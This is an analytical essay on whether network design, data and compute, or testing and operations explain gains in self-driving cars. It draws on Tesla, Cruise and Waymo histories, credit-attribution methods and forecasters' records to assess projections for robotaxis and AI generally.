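Tesla's change is easier to date. Version 12 of its driving software reached most customers in March 2024, on cars they already owned, so the cameras and onboard computers stayed the same. The older software already contained transformers, so adding them can't explain any improvement in version 12.

The improvement is hard to measure. Tesla publishes no record of interventions per mile for each software version. Its quarterly safety reports include crash rates, but these mix Full Self-Driving with a simpler lane-keeping system that people use mainly on motorways, with a human supervising in both cases. Tesla reported one crash for every 7.63 million miles with Autopilot engaged in the first quarter of 2024, when most customers still had the old version for most of that quarter, and one for every 7.44 million miles a year later. The slightly worse figure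 is therefore poor evidence against version 12.

The best before-and-after data come from owners who log their drives, and each time they take over, on a volunteer website called the FSD Community Tracker. They reported going further between interventions on version 12 than on version 11. But these logs are biased, because the owners are enthusiasts who choose where to drive and differ over what counts as an intervention. An owner who has learned that the car always fails at one junction may take over before it or avoid the route, so the next version looks better even if it would fail there too. People also try a better system on harder roads, which can make it look worse than it is. AMCI Testing, which evaluates vehicles for carmakers, drove more than 1,000 miles with later releases of version 12 in 2024, and its drivers intervened about once every 13 miles, but it published no matching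 test of version 11.

Using motorway miles as a control would allow a better comparison, because version 12 at first changed only how the cars drove on city streets. On motorways they used the older software until late 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interventions per 1,000 miles fell from 20 to 10 in cities and from 4 to 3 on motorways. The motorway software hadn't changed, so the 25% fall there must reflect something else, such as more relaxed drivers or better weather. If the same influences cut city interventions by 25%, from 20 to 15, the new software accounts only for the fall from 15 to 10, half of the apparent gain. This assumes that those influences affect both kinds of road equally, which is doubtful for spring 2024, when Tesla gave many owners a free one-month trial. The drivers who joined then may have been especially nervous in city traffic.

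Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure the effect of the whole release. Tesla changed its training method, but it also chose new training video and was rapidly adding computing power. It reported that its capacity for training AI grew by more than 130% in the first quarter of 2024. To credit end-to-end training with the gain, Tesla would have to show how much better version 11 would have become with the same video and processors.

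### Tesla's older and newer computers

A second comparison is between Tesla cars with two different generations of onboard computer. Both benefit from the same engineers and fleet data. According to Quartz (2026), Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that the older computer, Hardware 3 (HW3), "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He said a key reason was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory.

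Musk went further at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. He said HW3's effective bandwidth is only about an eighth of that of its successor, AI4, rather than the third it was designed to have (IT之家, *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷*, 2026). He blamed a component that another company had designed for the chip, and said it was "like a hardware defect". He didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem. *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu* (Wietlisbach, 2026) describes this as his first admission of a hardware fault in the roughly four million cars affected.

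Memory bandwidth limits the size of a network that has to act quickly. The chip can hold only a small part of a large network at once, so it must fetch the rest from memory every time it calculates what to do. Tesla's current system sends 36 commands a second, so the most data a chip could read for each command is its bandwidth per second divided by 36.

| | HW3 as specified | HW3 by Musk's ratio | AI4 |
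|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per chip (gigabytes per second) | 68 | About 28 | 224 |
| Most data read per command (gigabytes) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.2 |

At one byte per weight, HW3 could therefore use a network of at most about 800 million weights. The practical limit is lower because camera images and intermediate results also need bandwidth. AI4 could use a network eight times as large. The table's bandwidths come from IT之家. Other published figures for AI4 run as high as 384 gigabytes per second, which would put HW3's effective rate at 48 gigabytes per second.

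The history of the chip suggests why newer networks suit it badly. A Silicon Valley 101 article carried by TMTPost reports that Tesla designed the chip in 18 months and had the first working samples in December 2017. The transformer paper appeared that June, when much of the design work must already have been done. The engineers were probably designing for convolutional networks, which reuse each weight across an image and so do many calculations for each weight they fetch. Kerry Liu, a former senior manager of AI hardware at Tesla, told Silicon Valley 101 that the first samples had essentially no faults. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's account, unless the weakness went unnoticed until networks became large enough to expose it.

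Musk has a reason to prefer the new explanation. Tesla told buyers from 2016 that their cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, and sold the software for as much as $15,000. Electrek (2026) reports class actions over this in the United States, China and Australia. Tesla looks less responsible if a supplier's defect is to blame than if its own forecast was wrong. If the chip runs at 40% of its specification, the gap between old and new cars also exaggerates how far driving software has outgrown a non-defective computer from 2019.

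The cars differ in their cameras and software as well as their onboard computing power. Quartz reports that the older ones would also need new cameras. In late 2025 Tesla offered version 14 only on the newer computer, and Elluswamy said a reduced "V14 Lite" for HW3 would follow, according to Electrek (2025). A gap in performance could therefore come from the smaller network, the older cameras or the slower computer.

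Tesla could separate some of these by running the Lite network on newer cars. Comparing it with the same network on HW3 would show the effect of the cameras and computer. Comparing it with the full version 14, also on newer cars, would show the effect of the larger network. The fourth combination is impossible because the full network doesn't fit on HW3, but the other three would still be informative. Upgrading the computer in an old car without changing its cameras would help separate the effects of the two, but it isn't likely soon. Electrek reports that Tesla's next chip was not yet in production in July 2026 and would go first into its humanoid robot. In October the company skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrades (Lambert 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

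Tesla's admission that a software update can't fix its HW3 cars is still some evidence, because a company would not lightly say this to so many customers. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) estimates that the problem affects 3.5 million vehicles, or 40% of all Teslas on the road. Knowing about transformers and having the industry's largest store of driving video were evidently not enough to give HW3 cars full autonomy.

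Tesla's newer computer, AI4, hasn't been sufficient by itself either. Tesla runs some driverless taxis in Texas, but in October 2026 it was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year. It also plans a version of AI4 with 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Electrek (2026) takes this as a sign that memory is already tight and that neural networks could outgrow AI4 as they outgrew HW3. That is reasonable, although a company may add memory for convenience long before it becomes a limit.

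### Cruise had modern networks and still failed

Waymo and Tesla are survivors, and studying only survivors makes whatever they share look like the cause of their success. Cruise, a General Motors company that did not survive, is a useful counterexample. In 2021 its engineers described a forecaster that used attention to connect road users, and by 2022 its driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. Cruise did not disclose enough to compare its networks with Waymo's, but it had moved beyond the technology of the DARPA contests.

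On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. A camera had captured the woman's legs throughout, and the system detected them briefly, but it didn't classify or track her as a pedestrian.

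A better perception network might have kept track of the pedestrian, but a more direct fix was to change what the car did when it was unsure what it had hit. Cruise recalled its fleet so that the cars would stay still after such a crash. As with the Uber crash in Tempe, engineers could correct the most harmful behaviour without a new kind of network.

Cruise's conduct afterwards ended its service. It didn't properly tell regulators that the car had dragged the woman, and California suspended its permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into the business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

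Cruise's failure shows that modern networks are not enough to sustain a driverless service. We can't infer from it whether the networks made Cruise's cars drive better, because a company whose software is improving can still lose its permits for withholding information about part of a crash from the authorities.

### Adding up the credit

These histories involve causes that reinforce one another. Dolgov told the Cheeky Pint podcast that an improvement to the architecture, data or training of Waymo's foundation model has "massive amplification and ripple effects", because the driver, the simulator and the critic are all derived from it. A better simulator then gives the driver better practice. When causes interact this way, their separate contributions don't add up to the total improvement.

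In an invented example, a car fails 100 times on a fixed test. A new network design alone would cut the failures to 80, more data alone to 70, and both together to 30.

| Order of the changes | Credit to the design | Credit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design first, then data | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 70 |
| Data first, then design | 70 − 30 = 40 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 70 |
| Average of both orders | 30 | 40 | 70 |

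The design change alone prevents 20 failures and the data change alone prevents 30, for a sum of 50, but together they prevent 70. Removing the design change from the finished system brings back 40 failures, and removing the data change brings back 50, for a sum of 90. Neither sum equals 70 because preventing 20 of the failures takes both changes. The first sum leaves out those 20, and the second counts them twice.

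Averaging over the orders gives each change half of the shared 20. Economists call the result the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings. The shares always add up to the total, but the even split is a convention that no experiment could show to be right or wrong. It ignores whether one change led to the other. If the company collected the extra data only because the new design could use them, then without the design it would have had neither, and failures would have stayed at 100. Someone asking what would have happened without the design could reasonably credit the design with all 70.

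The method also requires numbers that company histories don't provide. Waymo's move from its fourth generation to its fifth gives something like the 100 and the 30, but on different streets. The 80 and the 70 would have to come from cars that Waymo never put on the road. With six possible causes, such as network design, end-to-end training, pretraining, data and compute, sensors, and simulation, a full calculation requires results from 64 versions of the system and averages over the 720 orders in which the changes could be made. A company follows only one of those orders, and usually makes several changes at once.

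### How researchers divided the credit for language models

Researchers have tried this for language models, where companies and universities have published many more results. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 200 evaluations of models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law like the one in Waymo's study, with better methods making each parameter and each training example count for more as the years pass:

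L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

N and D are again model size and amount of data, t is time in years, and g and h are the estimated rates of improvement. A positive g means a model released later performs like a larger model from an earlier year. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a model trained two years later needs one-eighth of the compute.

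In an analysis that used Shapley values to divide the credit, growth in compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and better algorithms for the rest. The transformer alone was estimated to be worth a 3- to 46-fold increase in compute. The range is wide because it is hard to isolate one invention's effect in results from many laboratories with different data and tuning.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) questioned a central assumption of this work. Earlier estimates implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models, one at a time, they found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, from published studies, added less than another tenfold. Together, these explained a gain of under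 100-fold, leaving most of the estimated progress unaccounted for.

They found much of it by testing at several scales. When they trained transformers and LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, with increasing amounts of compute, the transformers' error fell faster. Most of the other innovations gave about the same advantage at every size. Extrapolating these trends to the largest models brought the explained gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

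A steeper curve amounts to a saving in compute. Suppose the two designs perform equally well at some small compute budget, and let C be the compute as a multiple of that budget. Suppose also, with invented exponents, that as compute grows, error falls as C^−0.10 for the older design and C^−0.12 for the transformer. To match a transformer using compute C, the older design needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. That is about 2.5 times as much compute at 100 times the starting budget, and about 16 times as much at a million times the starting budget.

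Transformers may matter more for self-driving than Wayformer's 2% lead over MultiPath++ would suggest. The best reason to think so is the language results, since an ablation on a small dataset would have made transformers look unimportant there too.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the result applies to driving. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond the models they trained, and they compared transformers with a type of network that few people have tried to improve since 2017. Smith and colleagues found that convolutional networks kept up with transformers in image recognition, even at large scale. Driving models are also small compared with language models. The largest language models of 2023 took an estimated 10^25 operations to train, about 100,000 times the larger budgets in Waymo's forecasting study. With the invented exponents above, the transformer's advantage would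 be a tenth as large at Waymo's scale. The cars' computers further limit the size of the networks, although the large models that Waymo and others distill into smaller ones may be big enough for the transformer's advantage to matter.

The source of transformers' advantage may be a better guide than its size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words because they couldn't make as much use of a long context. If the same is true of driving, transformers should help little in a forecaster that reads one second of history, as MultiPath++ did, and much more in a system that has to remember a cyclist who went behind a van half a minute ago.

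### What a study of driving would need

Ho and colleagues could use published results because language researchers had tested hundreds of models on the same few collections of text. Driving has no equivalent, so a similar study would need a dated list of a company's software versions, with the network design, number of parameters, hours of driving data, training compute, sensors and onboard computer for each. It would also need every version's score on the same closed-loop test. The company could get those scores by running its old software in its current simulator, as long as the simulator could reproduce what the old sensors would have recorded.

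Old versions alone would not be enough, because the design changed as the scale grew. The company would also have to train older designs with current data and methods, using several amounts of compute for each. Its engineers should spend as much time tuning the older design as the transformer. Waymo trained 84 models to find one scaling law for forecasting, so adding a recurrent or graph network would roughly double the work, which a company of its size could manage.

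For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two versions, researchers would need about 1,500 failures from the worse one. Waymo's driverless cars have had three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, so road data can't provide enough failures of the kind people care about most. Simulation can provide enough failures, but researchers would have to check that versions that fail less often in simulation also crash less often on the road. Waymo could begin with minor collisions, which are common enough to compare between releases, if it recorded which software each car was running and on which streets.

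## What the answer changes for forecasts

Until someone runs such a study, forecasters have to choose an explanation for the gains, because each one implies a different projection. For example, they could use their explanation to assess roboticist Rodney Brooks's January 2018 prediction that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports five cities with Waymo service at the end of 2025. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports 14 in September 2026, one more than Herger's count of metropolitan areas.

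### Three projections to 50 cities

If data and compute caused the gains, forecasters can extrapolate, because companies can plan how much of each to add. Brooks counted three cities with Waymo service at the start of 2025. By September 2026, 20 months later, there were 14, nearly five times as many. If the number kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 50 in about January 2028. However, the number of cities is only a partial measure of how well the software drives.

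If testing and operations were the limit, the number of launches depends on how many cities a company can prepare at once, and good laboratory results are little help in predicting when launches will happen. Waymo added nine cities in the first eight months of 2026. It would reach 50 cities in about May 2029 at that pace, or in about February 2032 at its average pace since the start of 2025.

If a new network design caused the gains, there is no trend to extrapolate. The present design might let Waymo expand to 20 or 30 cities and then fail in, say, heavy snow, and the next advance would depend on another discovery. If useful discoveries come at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−2/5), or 33%, and the chance of none in ten years is about 14%. A forecast would therefore have to cover a very wide range of dates.

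| Main cause | 50 cities reached | What would favour it by late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | No particular date | Progress stalls despite more data, or a newcomer with a new design and little data catches up |
| Data and compute | About January 2028 | Failures on the same streets fall steadily as training grows, with no change of design |
| Testing and operations | 2029 to 2032 | Launches follow permits, vehicles and staff, while failure rates on the same streets hardly change |

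The number of cities alone won't answer the question, because two of the projected dates are only 16 months apart. The number also depends on how people count cities. Chandler, the suburb where Waymo began, is itself one of the 100 largest US cities, so counting municipalities would put Waymo's total above 14. The rate of remote assistance on a fixed set of streets would be more informative than either count.

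### What held up the 2026 launches

The launches of 2026 suggest that operations and permits largely determine when a city opens. Holt's *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026) reported on 8 July that Waymo would remove human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. All but Las Vegas opened about eight weeks later, at first only to people who had signed up, who were let in gradually. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride from 14 October. Eight weeks is very little time to develop a new network, so the software was probably almost ready in July.

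Waymo also needed state approval to open in San Diego. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026) reported the California regulator's approval on 14 August, and the San Diego service opened less than three weeks later. Lambert reported that Waymo enlarged its service in five areas during one week in October, and the cars are unlikely to have learned to drive in all five that week.

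But permits don't explain why Waymo had software good enough for several new cities at once. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how hard it is to separate software from operations. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks concludes that Waymo had too few people on duty. Waymo's remedy included a software update that gives the cars information about an outage so they can proceed more decisively. Either more staff or better software could have prevented the jam.

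### Forecasts that failed

Earlier forecasters did badly. Gizmodo, GearBrain (2020) and *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) collected some of the best-known predictions.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Jin, Baidu (2015) | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft (2016) | Most Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
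| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary (2016) | Fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Waymo (2018) | 20,000 Jaguars make up to a million trips a day in the near future | About 71,000 trips a day in March 2026 |

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true yet. Several of the companies gave up, and *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while*, from the American think tank AEI, describes how Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volkswagen left the field between 2020 and 2022.

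These failures don't show which explanation is right. The executives may have expected too much of the networks of 2016 or of small datasets, or they may have mistaken a good demonstration for a product. They were also raising money, so their public statements are weak evidence of what informed people believed.

### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a better-documented record because he bet on his forecasts. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and then made about a dozen similar bets. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), he concedes that he lost, since Phoenix was the only clear case by the deadline. He had put the probability at 60% in April 2016. In hindsight he thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable, and 10% about as unreasonable as 60%.

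Christiano disputes that everyone was too optimistic. Most of the people he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He stresses that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than academic benchmarks suggest.

In a comment under the post, he gave a new median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for service in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo passed ten during 2026. At least 12 of its 14 cities are among the 50 largest, though some riders had to join a waiting list until October. His second forecast was wrong by months, compared with about three years for the first. One good result is weak evidence of skill, and he had revised the number within a minute of posting it.

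Some of Christiano's bets had a stricter condition, that the service cover more than half of a city's commutes, allowing for days when bad weather stops the cars. If 70% of homes and 70% of workplaces are in the service area, and the two are independent, only 49% of commutes start and end inside it. His median forecast for ten cities meeting this condition was about January 2027. Companies don't publish the share of commutes they cover, so outsiders can't easily check whether a city qualifies.

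### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks's prediction about 50 cities will probably hold. To prove it wrong, Waymo and its rivals would have to add 36 cities in the 16 months before 2028, twice the pace of 2026. Even the exponential projection reaches only about 48 cities. Brooks declared the prediction correct in the summer of 2026, 18 months before the deadline (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). But he expected Waymo to finish that year in ten cities, and it had 14 by September.

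Another of his predictions came out worse. In 2018 he wrote that no major city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one. But he does not count it as the technology that companies promised, because remote workers help the cars.

Brooks's objection depends partly on how often people help the cars remotely. He wrote that cars were believed to need help every few miles. The California figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply one stop for remote assistance about every 200 miles. Cars may also ask for advice without stopping, so the true rate could be higher, but the published rate is much lower than the one he described.

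For the decade to 2036, Brooks predicts that Waymo and Zoox will decide the fate of American self-driving cars, that "no one else matters", and that the rate of human intervention will determine whether they make a profit. His dismissal of other companies already looks doubtful. He wrote in mid-2026 that all of Tesla's robotaxis had a human driver aboard or in a car following behind, but by late July Tesla had reported 380,000 miles without a human supervisor. His prediction about profit is plausible but still untested.

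The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have a longer-term bet, which is still open. Under the terms in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, on codinghorror, Carmack wins $10,000 for charity if Level 5 cars, which can drive in all conditions, are commercially available in major cities by January 2030. Even if Waymo served all 100 of the largest cities at Level 4, that would not be enough for Carmack to win.

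### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of vision, gave the best-known explanation of why self-driving took so long. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress is "a march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration needs only the first nine. Karpathy recalled a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, six years before the company opened its driverless service to the public.

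He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, the three nines between one failure per 1,000 miles and one per million would take five to seven and a half years.

Data from Tesla owners suggest a slower pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. For driving, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted the distance between disengagements logged by owners into time. If failures come at a constant rate, the horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, so an average of 60 minutes gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that pace, each added nine of reliability, a tenfold drop in the failure rate, would take 3.3 doublings, or about five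 and a half years. Three nines would take nearly 17 years.

The two estimates may measure different things. Karpathy was recalling internal work and was unsure of the number. The owners who log their drives choose where to go, and they may try harder roads as the software improves. Someone relying on METR's trend would not have expected unsupervised Teslas in Texas in 2026, but those cars drive only in limited areas, while the owners' logs cover the whole country.

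Equal effort for each nine of reliability doesn't favour one explanation over another. Karpathy describes engineers patching one kind of failure after another, which fits the view that testing mattered most, but scale can produce the same pattern. If failures fall as C^(−b), where C is compute, and compute grows by a factor of r every year, each nine (a tenfold drop in failures) takes 1/(b·log₁₀ r) years. With invented figures of b = 0.3 and fourfold annual growth in compute, each nine takes about five and a half years. If the curve has a floor, as Waymo's forecasting results hint, later nines take longer.

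The public data for 2026 don't test the claim either, because Waymo may have used better software to take on harder driving instead of to reduce crashes. Karpathy also argued that self-driving was nowhere near finished, and that is still true by his standard, which is that people no longer need a driving licence. He helped to build Tesla's approach and thinks it will scale better than Waymo's.

### From driving to AI in general

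Some people take this history as evidence that AI will progress slowly everywhere. Driving is one task among thousands, and most adults learn it. Carnegie Mellon had a vehicle driving itself in 1986, and General Motors alone later put more than $10 billion into Cruise, yet robotaxis still serve only some cities. If one task takes decades to go from demonstration to product, they argue, AI that can do most jobs should take at least as long. Karpathy told Patel that his years at Tesla had made him expect AI to take longer.

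One reply is that most work tolerates far more errors than driving does. Patel put human drivers' error rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years, and few people would demand that reliability from a program that writes code. Christiano adds that software engineers can test their work before anyone relies on it, whereas a driver makes a long series of snap judgements. In Karpathy's terms, tests that catch 99% of errors add two nines of reliability without any improvement in the model.

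Karpathy answers that an error in important software can leak the personal data of millions of people. This is a good argument about banks and hospitals, but it is weaker for the many programs whose failures do little harm. He and Patel also agree that a coding system would produce seven years' worth of human output in much less time.

Another difference is that a car's computer draws on the car's battery, a limit that doesn't apply to a language model in a data centre. A reader's comment under Christiano's post estimated that Tesla's chip, at 36 watts, uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, or about 0.65% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that drew ten times the power would use 6.5%, and one that drew a hundred times as much would use 65%. Tesla's admission about its older cars supports this argument, but KE:SAI's small model beat a much larger one in simulation, which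 suggests that model size isn't always what limits driving.

Physical capital and regulation also slow the spread of self-driving cars. Every additional robotaxi requires a car, whereas another copy of a language model requires only computing time, and Karpathy accepted that work with "bits" is far easier to expand. Permits explain less of the delay, since Waymo had permission to operate in Phoenix long before it had a service that could expand to 14 cities. AEI notes that Arizona passed legislation to attract self-driving tests, and that 15 states enacted self-driving laws in 2018 alone.

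Patel also objected that developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which now come "for free" with pretrained models. If so, bringing AI into a new line of work might resemble taking a robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy questioned how much pretrained models provide. The driving experiments partly support both views, since pretraining greatly improved perception but improved the driving itself much less.

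Slow progress in driving was a poor guide to progress in software, and METR's comparison suggests that driving is unusual. In 2025 METR found that time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, compared with about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving. It found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential. By November 2026 it estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for its own tasks, which are mostly software.

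However, driving was the only field for which METR used results from everyday use instead of a benchmark, and METR warns that benchmarks are probably easier than real work. That difference may explain part of the gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job. By 2023, the lost bets had tempered Christiano's expectations, but he still gave about a 30% chance that AI would be as economically useful as cheap simulated human experts by July 2033.

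### Evidence for general methods

The same history can support optimism. Driving is a physical task among unpredictable people, where mistakes can kill. In 2016, many experts thought driverless taxis were far off. Companies have since replaced much of their hand-written code with learned networks, using designs and training methods that also work for language. If these methods can work in city traffic, they may eventually work in warehouses and homes, even if the first product arrives years late.

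The causes of the gains in self-driving cars determine how far those gains can guide forecasts for other machines. If the gains came mostly from general designs, pretraining and scale, other machines can use the same methods. But if they came mostly from lidar, detailed maps and years of testing, each new physical job may need its own long engineering programme. Waymo's record is consistent with both explanations because Waymo combines all of these.

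Brooks, whose company Robust AI makes warehouse robots, doubts that success with self-driving cars will carry over to humanoid robots. He points out that a driver has three controls (steering, engine power and brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints and must keep its balance. He also thinks developers are collecting the wrong data to teach robots to use their hands. Carmakers had an easier start because recordings of ordinary driving show the right actions. A better test of general methods would be whether a company with a mature driving model can get a different kind of robot to work unsupervised in much less time than driving took.
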